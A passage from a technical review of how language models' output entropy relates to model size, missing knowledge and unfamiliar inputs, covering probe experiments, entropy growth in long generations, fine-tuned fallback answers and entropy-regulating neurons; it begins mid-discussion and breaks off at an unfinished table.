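Ahdritz and colleagues next tested whether the small model's internal activity indicates which kind of uncertainty it has. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take this activity as input, to predict whether the large model's entropy would be low. To keep the probes from relying on the correlation between the two models' entropies, they used only tokens within a narrow band of small-model entropy. They also balanced the two classes and matched the immediately preceding tokens. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes trained on Wikipedia, for small-model entropies between 2 and 3 bits.

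| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The LLaMA probes scored above 0.9 on Wikipedia and around 0.8 or higher on kinds of text they hadn't been trained on. The Pythia probes transferred less well, especially to code. Within the same band, a threshold on the small model's own entropy scored little better than guessing, at 0.54 for LLaMA and 0.59 for Pythia. So the spread of the network's output doesn't reflect all the information the network contains about whether an answer is knowable.

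These scores come from an easier task than a practical detector would have to perform, because the researchers left out tokens for which the large model's entropy was neither high nor low. When they put those tokens back and split the classes at 1 bit of entropy, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

Another test needs neither a large model nor training. The small model receives the original text followed by one of its own likely next tokens, then a marker separating documents, then the original text again. A model that lacks a fact should tend to copy that token, which makes its new distribution sharper, while a model has less reason to copy when several continuations are acceptable. In telling these two cases apart, the test reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. It failed on Pythia, scoring about 0.54,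 so whether the method works may depend on the model.

### Why entropy rises during a long answer

All the entropies so far were measured on existing text, where a model's own errors can't accumulate. Cao and colleagues had base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters continue the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem. They used 5,000 examples of each kind and limited samples to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose as the models wrote, while their log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly.

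Other evidence suggests that models grow more certain as they read more of a human-written text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that some next tokens become almost perfectly predictable as the context gets longer.

The rise in spread in generated text probably comes from unlikely tokens. A model gives a little probability to each of thousands of them, so over a long text it will eventually sample one. That token becomes part of the context. Few similar contexts appeared in the training data, so the next distributions are flatter and the model is more likely to sample another unlikely token.

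Cao and colleagues capture this in a simplified model. At each step there is a probability q of drawing a token that appeared only once in training, and after that the entropy stays higher by a fixed amount C. If the starting entropy is H₀, the expected entropy after t tokens is

H₀ + [1 − (1 − q)^t] × C.

With q = 0.001 and C = 3 bits, the expected rise is 0.29 bits after 100 tokens and 1.90 bits after 1,000. In samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the highest-entropy passages were incoherent, and one string of broken web code averaged 11 bits per token. The lowest-entropy passages were repetitive or copied from the training data.

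Larger models mostly don't avoid this problem on prose. Cao and colleagues measured the gap between average entropy and log loss and fitted a scaling exponent that describes how quickly the gap changes with model size.

| Model families | Wikipedia and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.13, the gap is only 26% smaller in a model ten times larger. With −0.35 it is 55% smaller, and with 0.0 it is the same size.

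The difference between prose and code fits the rare-token explanation. In many kinds of text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^α, where rank is its place in a list from most to least common. When α is lower, rare words make up more of the text. Cao and colleagues found an α of 0.92 for the Wikipedia data, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for the code. Their simplified model predicts a scaling exponent of 1/α − 1, or 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33 respectively. These predictions are fairly close to the measured values, though three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

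Spread late in a long answer is not comparable with spread at its start. Two bits of entropy on the first word of a short answer may mean that the model lacks a fact, whereas two bits at the nine-hundredth token may result from an odd word several sentences earlier. Averaging over whole answers also makes a model look more uncertain if it writes longer ones. Running both models on the same human-written text, or measuring entropy at the first informative token of a short answer, is a safer way to compare sizes. This matters most for code, where entropy climbs faster in small models than in large ones and would exaggerate the difference between them.

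### Do small models lack more answers, or are they flatter on the same unknown question?

As the birth-month example showed, average entropy could be lower in large models because small models have learned fewer of the answers, or because small models also spread probability more evenly when neither model has learned the answer. Only the second explanation would support the claim about unfamiliar questions.

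The first cause is well supported. The gaps that Ahdritz and colleagues found at names and dates are cases where the large model had an answer and the small one didn't. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason. It found that OLMo 7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J needed a subject and its answer to appear together in the training text far less often than OLMo 1B did before they represented the relation between the two in a simple linear form. The paper cautions against drawing conclusions from three models.

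But the paired method can't test the second cause, because its epistemic label requires a narrow spread in the large model. Facts that neither model has learned end up in the other class, mixed with free choices. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build a cleaner dataset from questions with exactly one right answer, such as who wrote a given book, and reversed questions with many, such as naming a book by that author, but they couldn't produce a varied enough set of prompts.

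Chang and colleagues' figure of 90.2% weakly supports the second cause. Suppose the 70-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models were equally flat wherever both lacked the answer. Small random differences would then decide which model had the higher entropy, and it would be the small model in only about half of those contexts. To fit the 90.2%, such contexts could make up no more than about a fifth of the text. However, a model with 70 million parameters also lacks much ordinary grammar and phrasing, so the figure provides little evidence about missing facts in particular.

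Zucchet and Linderman give a theoretical reason to expect a gap on single questions. If a model can rescale its logits in one context without affecting others, then at the end of training the link between entropy and divergence holds in that context and not just on average. Of two such models, the one further from the truth would have the flatter distribution on that question. But the result guarantees this only for contexts in the training data, because training never corrects a model's spread on questions outside that data.

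Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, came closer to the necessary experiment. They gave about 12,000 multiple-choice questions to several models, including Qwen models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and examined entropy separately for right and wrong answers. Near-zero entropy was much more common among right answers. But the small model got many questions wrong that the large model can answer, so comparing the two models' wrong answers means comparing different sets of questions. The Qwen models may also have been instruction-tuned rather than base models.

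Another approach uses the popularity of a question's subject as a rough guide to whether a model learned the answer. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) did this with 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. It sampled 20 answers to each question at temperature 1 and computed their entropy, scaled to a maximum of 1. Entropy clustered near 0 for well-known facts and between 0.9 and 1.0 for obscure ones. *SpanUQ* (2026) found a similar pattern in biographies, with an average uncertainty score of 0.48 for subjects with fewer than 10,000 monthly Wikipedia page views and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. Neither paper breaks these results down by model size.

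*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) breaks down PopQA results by popularity and model size for six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but it reports accuracy improvements rather than entropy. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports entropy by both popularity and model size.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reported a result that goes against the whole pattern. It measured the mean token entropy of small models' answers in 35 combinations of model and dataset, and in 32 of them the entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether the answers were right or wrong. The paper also found that repeated samples could disagree enough to reveal uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with such low entropy unless the samples came from a higher temperature or the disagreement was concentrated in a few answers. Even so, the result suggests that a trend measured on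 running text may not hold for short answers to questions.

Pythia would suit a direct test because its training text is public. An experimenter could choose facts that the text doesn't contain, prompt models of every size for them in the same format, and compare entropy at the first answer token. If entropy were the same at every size, the gap in average entropy between small and large models would come only from small models having learned fewer answers. If entropy fell with size, larger models would be narrowing down answers they hadn't learned, like the model that had learned only that a poet was born in summer.

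## Experiments that make the input unfamiliar on purpose

A network always outputs a distribution, even for an input unlike anything in its training data. When the input contains little information the network can use, the shape of that distribution depends on the network's default behavior. Experimenters can study this behavior directly by distorting images, inventing words or training models on text about fictional people.

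### Reversion to a default prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the more inputs differed from the training data, the closer a network's predictions moved to a single constant. They trained networks on eight datasets, nearly all of them image datasets, and tested them on altered inputs such as noisy photographs, blurred faces and sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs. Many researchers had expected networks to respond to strange inputs with arbitrary and overconfident predictions.

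That constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which the paper calls the optimal constant solution:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct label of training example i, N is the number of examples and L is the loss. For log loss, the solution is the frequency of each label in the training data. A classifier trained on ten equally common kinds of object would therefore fall back on 10% for each, an entropy of 3.32 bits. But if 90% of the training images showed cats and the other nine kinds shared the rest, the fallback would have an entropy of only 0.79 bits. Reversion makes a distribution flat only if the training labels were varied.

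Kang and colleagues trace the effect to a weakening signal. Each layer multiplies the signal by learned weights and adds learned constants called biases. The weights respond mainly to the directions in which training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input produces a signal that lies partly outside those directions, so it shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the biases make up more of the output. When the researchers calculated what the biases alone would produce at a late layer, the result closely matched the optimal constant.

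Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and a familiar photograph of a cat puts the logit for "cat" 6 above the other nine, which are equal. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, and the entropy is 0.22 bits. If an odd drawing of a cat puts that logit only 1 above the others, the probability falls to 0.23 and the entropy rises to 3.22 bits, near the maximum.

A classifier's probabilities would also flatten if its outputs simply got smaller, so the team checked networks that predict a number and its standard deviation. The predicted standard deviation grew as the inputs became stranger, which smaller outputs would not explain.

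Not every unfamiliar input moved predictions toward the default. Handwritten digits that the researchers had altered to fool a classifier produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the default. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to its default prediction when the faces were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when the researchers added specks of noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce a strong wrong prediction if it contains a feature the network relies on.

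There is much less evidence for text. The only text experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews written by new users. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the new users' reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on ordinary inputs, so this selection alone could have produced part of the drift.

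For a language model, the equivalent of the optimal constant would be each token's overall frequency in the training text. (Parts of the network do push predictions towards common words, as the next section describes.) But an unfamiliar sentence usually contains familiar pieces, and a model can still use those. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, tested small language models on contexts whose last word clashes with the rest, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They compared the models' predictions with two simpler ones. The local prediction p_L uses only the last word, and the global prediction p_G uses everything except the last word. In English, Finnish and Mandarin, a product of the two described the models best:

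p(w) ∝ p_G(w)^λ₁ × p_L(w)^λ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights between 0 and 1.

Multiplying the two cues' probabilities favours words that fit both, so the result can be sharper than either cue alone. Suppose the last word allows "it" or "lunch" equally, and the rest of the sentence allows "it" or "was" equally. Each cue has an entropy of 1 bit. Averaging them would give 1.5 bits, but multiplying them leaves only "it", with zero entropy. The product fitted only slightly better than an average, and the experiment compared predictions rather than entropies. Even so, multiplication gives a reason why a language model's distribution need not flatten when the context is new.

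### Choosing what a model falls back on

If the fallback comes from the training labels, changing the labels should change the fallback. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, they used the surprisal of the correct letter. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. They then finetuned copies of the model on questions and answers, varying how they labelled the unfamiliar examples.

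Their reasoning was that a model can learn to answer a familiar training question by drawing on knowledge it already has. For an unfamiliar one it has no such link to use, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers unfamiliar questions usually receive. The best such blind guess is

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples and sᵢ is the answer or reward attached to each. This is the optimal constant again, but calculated from the unfamiliar examples alone.

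The first copy of the model was trained on MMLU questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second copy's familiar training questions had the same even spread, but half of its unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C. Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter and the second's towards 50% each for B and C. These distributions have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, although the two copies started with the same knowledge. The results are averages over many questions, so they describe single questions well only if the predictions varied little between questions.

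The trivia experiment used three copies:

- The first learned from the true answer to every training question. On unfamiliar test questions, it increasingly gave invented answers.
- The second learned to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, and it increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions.
- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but attached to randomly chosen questions. Its use of the reply didn't depend on how unfamiliar a test question was.

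The third copy shows that frequent exposure to the phrase wasn't enough. The model had to see it attached to questions it couldn't answer.

These results limit what spread can reveal, because a model that doesn't know the answer produces a flat distribution only if its learned fallback is flat. A stock reply of "I don't know" has almost no entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) adds that entropy does not separate such refusals from confident correct answers, so it becomes less useful as models learn to admit ignorance.

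Rewards can also determine what a model falls back on when a question is unfamiliar. In another MMLU experiment, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. A correct letter earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among the four letters earned −1.75 on average. The model could also abstain by choosing a fifth option, E. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining earned −3, which was worse than guessing, but increasingly chose E when abstaining earned 0.

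Always choosing B would also earn −1.75 on average if the correct letters were evenly spread. Unlike log loss, this reward doesn't penalise unwarranted confidence in one letter, so training with such rewards doesn't particularly favour a flat distribution when the model guesses.

The same pattern appeared in models trained to judge whether an answer was correct. If the unfamiliar training answers were all correct, the model increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, and if they were all wrong, as wrong. In both cases, the model became more certain of its rating even though it lacked the knowledge to support it.

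A model can also fall back on a vague answer. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, a conventionally fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog and its owner, a boy named Jimmy. A model trained with rewards that discouraged false detail said only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

All these experiments used a single model size, so they don't show whether small models fall back on flatter distributions. They do suggest that identical fine-tuning data could teach a large and a small model different fallbacks, because a question may be familiar to the large model but not to the small one. If the label for such a question is the true answer, the large model learns to recall the answer and the small model learns to guess. If developers use "I don't know" as the label only for questions the large model can't answer, the small model is trained on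 that label for just some of the questions it can't answer.

### Questions about things that don't exist

A question about an invented subject is unfamiliar to every model. *Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses such questions in UnknownBench, a collection of about 6,600 unanswerable questions and a similar number of answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about invented things, such as the capital of "Eprurg", and have counterparts about real ones, such as the capital of France. Others rest on a false premise, such as one that asks why human blood is colourless. A third group consists of real questions in which an invented word replaces a noun, so that "the orange stuff on my sushi" becomes "the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft".

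Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of the first answer token in Llama 2 models. At each size, entropy was generally lower on answerable questions. The contrast was greater in the base models than in the chat versions, whose entropies also varied less overall. The paper shows this with distributions for the 13-billion-parameter models and gives no average entropies by size. The results support the idea that, within a model, wider spread signals missing knowledge, but they don't show that the smaller models had flatter distributions than the larger ones.

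The paper also reports each model's perplexity on the question itself, and the distributions were almost identical for the base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But this perplexity measures how predictable the question's wording was, and two models could have the same perplexity on a question while having very different distributions over its answer.

Entropy provided information that the base models' replies did not. The 7-billion-parameter base model declined 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones, so its refusals barely distinguished between them. The chat version declined 25.5% and 10.1%, respectively. Refusals often begin with a stock phrase, which could partly explain why the entropy contrast was weaker in chat models. But even the 70-billion-parameter chat model declined only about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. When asked how many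 goals Ronaldo had scored "in his Skewintenk", it answered seven.

First-token entropy is a rough measure for these questions. A reply might begin "The capital city of Eprurg is", and nearly all the uncertainty would come later, when the model has to name a city. A false premise can also raise first-token entropy because there are many ways to begin explaining something that isn't true. Invented words often have unusual spellings, so higher entropy might reflect an odd string of letters instead of a missing fact.

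*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) addresses the last problem with a stricter design, comparing famous, obscure and invented names in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Obscure footballers have ordinary names, so spelling is less likely to explain a difference between them and famous players. Names are still difficult to match across model sizes because the smaller and larger models split text differently. The athletes' names take 2 to 8 tokens in the two smaller models and 4 to 11 in the two larger ones.

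Later training can also change how well a model recognises invented things. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of those two words. Before further training, the average probability of "real" was 0.938 higher for real things than for invented ones. After training on documents that confidently described something non-existent, the gap fell to 0.620. Real things still scored about 0.95, so the average for invented things must have risen from about 0.02 to about a third. The test measures a yes-or-no judgement, not the entropy of an answer, but a model that mistakes an invented name for a real one may be less likely to use a cautious fallback.

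### Training models on invented people

Researchers rarely know exactly which facts a commercial model has seen. They can avoid this problem by training a model on biographies of invented people and then asking it about people left out of the training data. Many such experiments adapt a dataset from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which generated biographies of 100,000 invented people by drawing each person's birthday, birthplace, university and other details at random. Because all birth months were equally likely, the best prediction for an unseen person gives each month a probability of 1/12.

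Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter model on a similar dataset. Throughout training, they recorded its predictions for people in the training data and for 16,000 people who were not in it. They compared the model's log loss with a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about any individual.

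The model first learned those overall frequencies, and its loss then stayed at the baseline for a while. At that stage, its distributions were about as flat as they should have been. When it began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on unseen people rose above the baseline because it started giving specific wrong answers about them with unwarranted confidence. Its entropy was still higher for unseen people than for those in the training data, and its top-token probability was still lower.

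Spread can separate known people from unknown ones even when the model is overconfident. The model in the earlier example gave January a probability of 0.9 whenever it hadn't learned the month. Its log loss was higher than that of an even guess, but its entropy was 0.81 bits, compared with zero for a month it had learned.

The training setup can explain this overconfidence, even though log-loss training should in theory produce calibration. The model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of people, and once it had seen them all, training no longer penalised confident guesses about strangers. Ordinary training text keeps introducing new people, so it should discourage such guesses more. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for models trained on large collections of natural text, but it may be a good guide to what happens when developers fine-tune a model repeatedly on a small set of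 facts.

It also complicates the claim about small models. The model's predictions about strangers were flattest before it had learned about any individuals and sharpened as it gained knowledge, which fits the idea that less knowledgeable models make flatter predictions. But Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people in a memory of fixed size could make their names harder to tell apart internally. The model would then mistake unseen names for known ones more easily, and the confidence gap would shrink. If so, a small model with too many facts to store could make sharper predictions about unfamiliar names than a larger model trained on the same facts. They left this for future work.

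In that dataset, a person's name contained no useful information about the other facts, although real names often do. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and linked surnames to particular attributes, such as birthplaces. Each person had the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random one otherwise. The researchers trained models on half of these people, then created unseen people by changing the middle names of those in the training data. They tested whether entropy, perplexity and other signals could distinguish answers about the people in the training data from answers about the unseen people.

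Some of these methods worked well when ρ was zero but did much worse as ρ rose to 0.9. The result was similar when the team continued training SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on text about the invented people.

Entropy is a weaker signal of unfamiliarity when surnames predict birthplaces. If there are 200 possible birthplaces and ρ is zero, the correct distribution for an unseen person has an entropy of 7.64 bits. If ρ is 0.9, it gives the surname's usual city a probability of just over 0.9, and the entropy falls to 1.23 bits. A model that produced this second distribution would be confident about someone it had never encountered, but it would be calibrated, because its guess would be right about 90% of the time for new people from the same population. Like the small model that guessed June for every woman named June, it would have learned a good general pattern but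 no facts about the individual.

That calculation explains only part of the fall. If a model had memorised everyone in the training data, its entropy for those people would be near zero, and a threshold of 1 bit would still separate the two groups perfectly. The measured failure means the groups overlapped, either because the models were even more confident about strangers than the pattern justified or because they hadn't fully learned the people they had seen. The second explanation has some support, since stronger surname patterns also reduced accuracy on people in the training data.

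Wang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in larger public models. Their rough substitute for ρ was how often the subjects of a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which appears with the phrase "computer scientist" in far fewer articles. Most detection methods did little better than guessing where such associations were strongest.

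They also fine-tuned the models trained on invented people to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. This became less effective as the link between surname and attribute grew stronger. The models had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and the decline also occurred in the larger ones.

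## The parts of the network that widen or narrow the distribution

A network can flatten or sharpen its own distribution while barely changing the ranking of the tokens, much as a user does by changing the temperature. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced part of this effect to individual neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from its input and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the network's internal signal.

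Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The final list for the current position is the hidden state, and its length is the hidden dimension, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small. Two steps turn the hidden state into logits. Normalisation rescales the list so that its overall size is the same in every context. The unembedding then multiplies the rescaled list, number by number, by a learned list for each token and adds up the products to get that token's logit.

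### Entropy neurons

GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. About a dozen directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on any of those logits. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that write only to these directions but have unusually large output weights. Training penalises large weights, which suggests that these "entropy neurons" serve a purpose.

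They act through normalisation:

1. The neuron adds a large amount in the ignored directions, which increases the size of the hidden state.
2. Normalisation divides by a larger number to restore the standard size, so the part of the hidden state that affects the logits shrinks.
3. The unembedding produces smaller logits with smaller gaps between them, and the softmax turns these into a flatter distribution.

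Suppose the hidden state has a size of 10 and a neuron adds 17.3 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new size is 20, so normalisation divides by twice as much and every logit halves. Three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, with an entropy of 0.64 bits. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 leaves the same token most likely, but changes the probabilities to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and raises the entropy to 1.20 bits.

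This is equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to 2, except that the neuron can do it in some contexts and not in others. This matters for the theory of calibration because Zucchet and Linderman's link between entropy and divergence in a single context requires a model that can rescale its logits there without affecting other contexts. Entropy neurons are one way to do this.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time, replacing each neuron's activation with its average over many texts, and measured the change in log loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation divisor held at its original value. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. If, for example, an ablation changed the loss by 0.10 bits normally and by 0.02 bits with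 the divisor fixed, normalisation would account for 80% of the neuron's effect.

The researchers found entropy neurons in every family they examined, but normalisation explained much less of their effect in some families than in others.

| Model | Parameters | Share of the effect that passes through normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | about 80% |
| Pythia | 410 million and 1 billion | 30–40% |
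| Gemma | 2 billion | 30–40% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | about 80% |
| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | about 80% |

The smallest and largest models have the same share, so the differences track model family rather than size. Training methods may explain them. Two Pythia models with 160 million parameters differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The one trained with dropout had more strongly ignored directions for entropy neurons to use. These results don't suggest that small models have flatter distributions because their entropy neurons are stronger. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training, so these neurons don't seem to explain why base and chat models differ in confidence either.

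### Hedging on repeated text

When a passage repeats, a model can use components called induction heads to copy the next token from the earlier occurrence, and the entropy of its prediction falls sharply. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text, repeated once. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially during the second occurrence. When the researchers held the most influential one at its average activation from the first occurrence, entropy dropped by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the distribution much flatter. In ordinary text containing a repeated six-token phrase, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20%.

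The induction heads help trigger this response. Disabling three of them by forcing them to attend only to the first token lowered the neuron's activation nearly to its level on unrepeated text.

Flattening the distribution makes sense here because a repeated sequence may not continue the same way. After a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", the next "Mr." may introduce someone else. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the copied token is right but prevents a very large loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong, so log-loss training should favour it.

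But repeated text gives the model strong evidence for its prediction, which is nearly the opposite of lacking a fact. The experiment shows that a network can regulate its spread, but not that it does so on unfamiliar questions. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) further examines the link with copying by studying these neurons when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training.

### What happens without normalisation

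If entropy neurons depend on normalisation, removing it should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced its varying divisor with a fixed average in GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models to adapt them to the change. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons increased the log loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on that of the altered version.

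The altered GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident. Its mean entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats (4.13 to 3.65 bits), although its log loss stayed close to the original's. Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large to come only from losing the entropy neurons, since other parts of the network also had to process signals of varying size. At best, then, the comparison gives an upper limit on how much these neurons contribute to the spread.

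On three of 10,000 test texts, the largest altered model had losses of up to 5 million nats on single tokens. These texts contained control characters, or combinations of them, that were absent from its fine-tuning data. Normalisation limits the size of the hidden state and hence of the logits. Without that limit, an unfamiliar input can produce an extremely sharp distribution.

Normalisation also complicates the explanation of why networks revert to a default prediction on strange inputs. If an unfamiliar input only weakened the signal, normalisation would scale it back up and the distribution would stay just as sharp. For the network to revert, something else, such as the learned biases or the output of entropy neurons, has to take up a larger share of the hidden state.

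### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a language model's natural default prediction. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M. Its training text is public, so they could count the tokens.

These token-frequency neurons change each token's logit according to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of the frequency to every logit. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, its logit gains 0.69 relative to the other's, which doubles its odds against that token. A neuron with the opposite sign would halve those odds. Unlike an entropy neuron, which rescales all the gaps between logits by the same factor, a token-frequency neuron can change the ranking of tokens.

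The researchers identified these neurons by ablating neurons in the last layer, then repeating the ablation while preventing any change along the frequency direction. For some neurons, preventing that change removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, although in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger influence on how far the output lay from the overall token frequencies.

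When one of the Pythia neurons is more active, it brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely. This happens because Pythia predicts common tokens more often than they occur. If "the" made up 5% of the text and the model gave it 9%, lowering its probability would bring the model closer to the true frequency. The neuron's effect also depends on context. In repeated text, holding it near its usual activation made the output distribution flatter.

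Across 10,000 tokens, Pythia 410M's high-entropy distributions were closer to the overall word frequencies than its low-entropy ones were. This fits the idea that the model falls back on common words when it is unsure, but flat distributions would tend to be close to the word frequencies even without a fallback. Stolfo and colleagues measured distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's output from the frequencies, which is large whenever the model gives very little probability to tokens that are common overall. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A sharp prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 1.85 bits, while an even split has a divergence of only 0.10 bits, even though it contains no information about frequency. The ablations are better evidence because they show that particular neurons move the output along the frequency direction.

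*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats both kinds of neuron as adjustments to the output, separate from the computation that produces a model's statements about its own confidence. A neuron can flatten a distribution without encoding whether the model knows the answer.

### Does a narrow hidden state flatten the output?

Small models usually have smaller hidden dimensions, which restricts the distributions they can produce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the hidden dimension is too small relative to the variety of next-token distributions in a language, a model must get some of them wrong, however good its other layers are.

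A hidden state with too few dimensions could flatten the distribution. In an extreme case, the hidden state is a single number h, and the unembedding gives "cat", "dog" and "fish" logits of h, 0 and −h. A positive h favours "cat" and a negative h favours "fish", but no value makes "dog" the most likely token. When "dog" is correct, loss is lowest at h = 0, which gives each token a probability of 1/3 and the distribution an entropy of 1.58 bits. The output is then flat even if the earlier layers have identified the right answer.

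Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a milder form of this restriction leads real models to give too much probability to tokens that shouldn't come next. This would help explain why top-p sampling and similar methods improve generated text.

The restriction on the most likely token disappears with a second dimension. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give that token its correct probability to any desired precision, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, the tokens' learned lists could point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and the hidden state could point at the right one. A distribution that is possible in principle can still be very hard to learn, though, because with 50,000 tokens, neighbours on the circle would be so close together that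 separating them clearly would require logits in the billions.

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) trained new unembeddings for several trained models, limiting how many dimensions the unembeddings could use and keeping the other layers fixed. Performance dropped noticeably with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions, whatever the size of the model. They also found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. The 160-million-parameter model's perplexity on a Wikipedia test set rose from 30.5 at its best to 33.4 at the end.

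These experiments measured loss rather than entropy, and the evidence for the late decline comes from a single model family. Many models that researchers call small are also above the threshold, such as Qwen3-1.7B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048. If the limit matters, it should matter most for models with a few hundred million parameters.

Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow hidden state does its main harm during training. After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates how every logit should change and passes this correction back through the unembedding to the earlier layers. A narrow hidden state can carry only part of the correction. In five model families, 95–99% of the correction's size was lost at this step, and wider models lost less.

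To isolate the effect of the unembedding's width, researchers trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in how many dimensions the unembedding could use, from 32 to 4,096. The widest model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest reached at the end of training, after about 11 billion. The narrow models learned less from the same text, so their loss was higher. A calibrated model's average entropy equals its expected log loss, so if these models are calibrated, the narrow ones should also have flatter distributions on average.

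Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether limited width alone prevents models from matching their training data. For about 84,000 contexts in Pythia's training text, Izzo counted which tokens came next and fitted the closest distributions that a hidden dimension of 2,560 allows, with no other restriction. These distributions matched the counts far better than any trained Pythia model did, including the 12-billion-parameter version, so width wasn't the main obstacle on this sample. However, real models handle vastly more contexts, and the fit might get worse as the number of contexts grows.

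The same experiment provides entropies for three sizes, here converted from nats to bits:

| Model | Mean entropy, all contexts | Mean entropy, worst-matched tenth |
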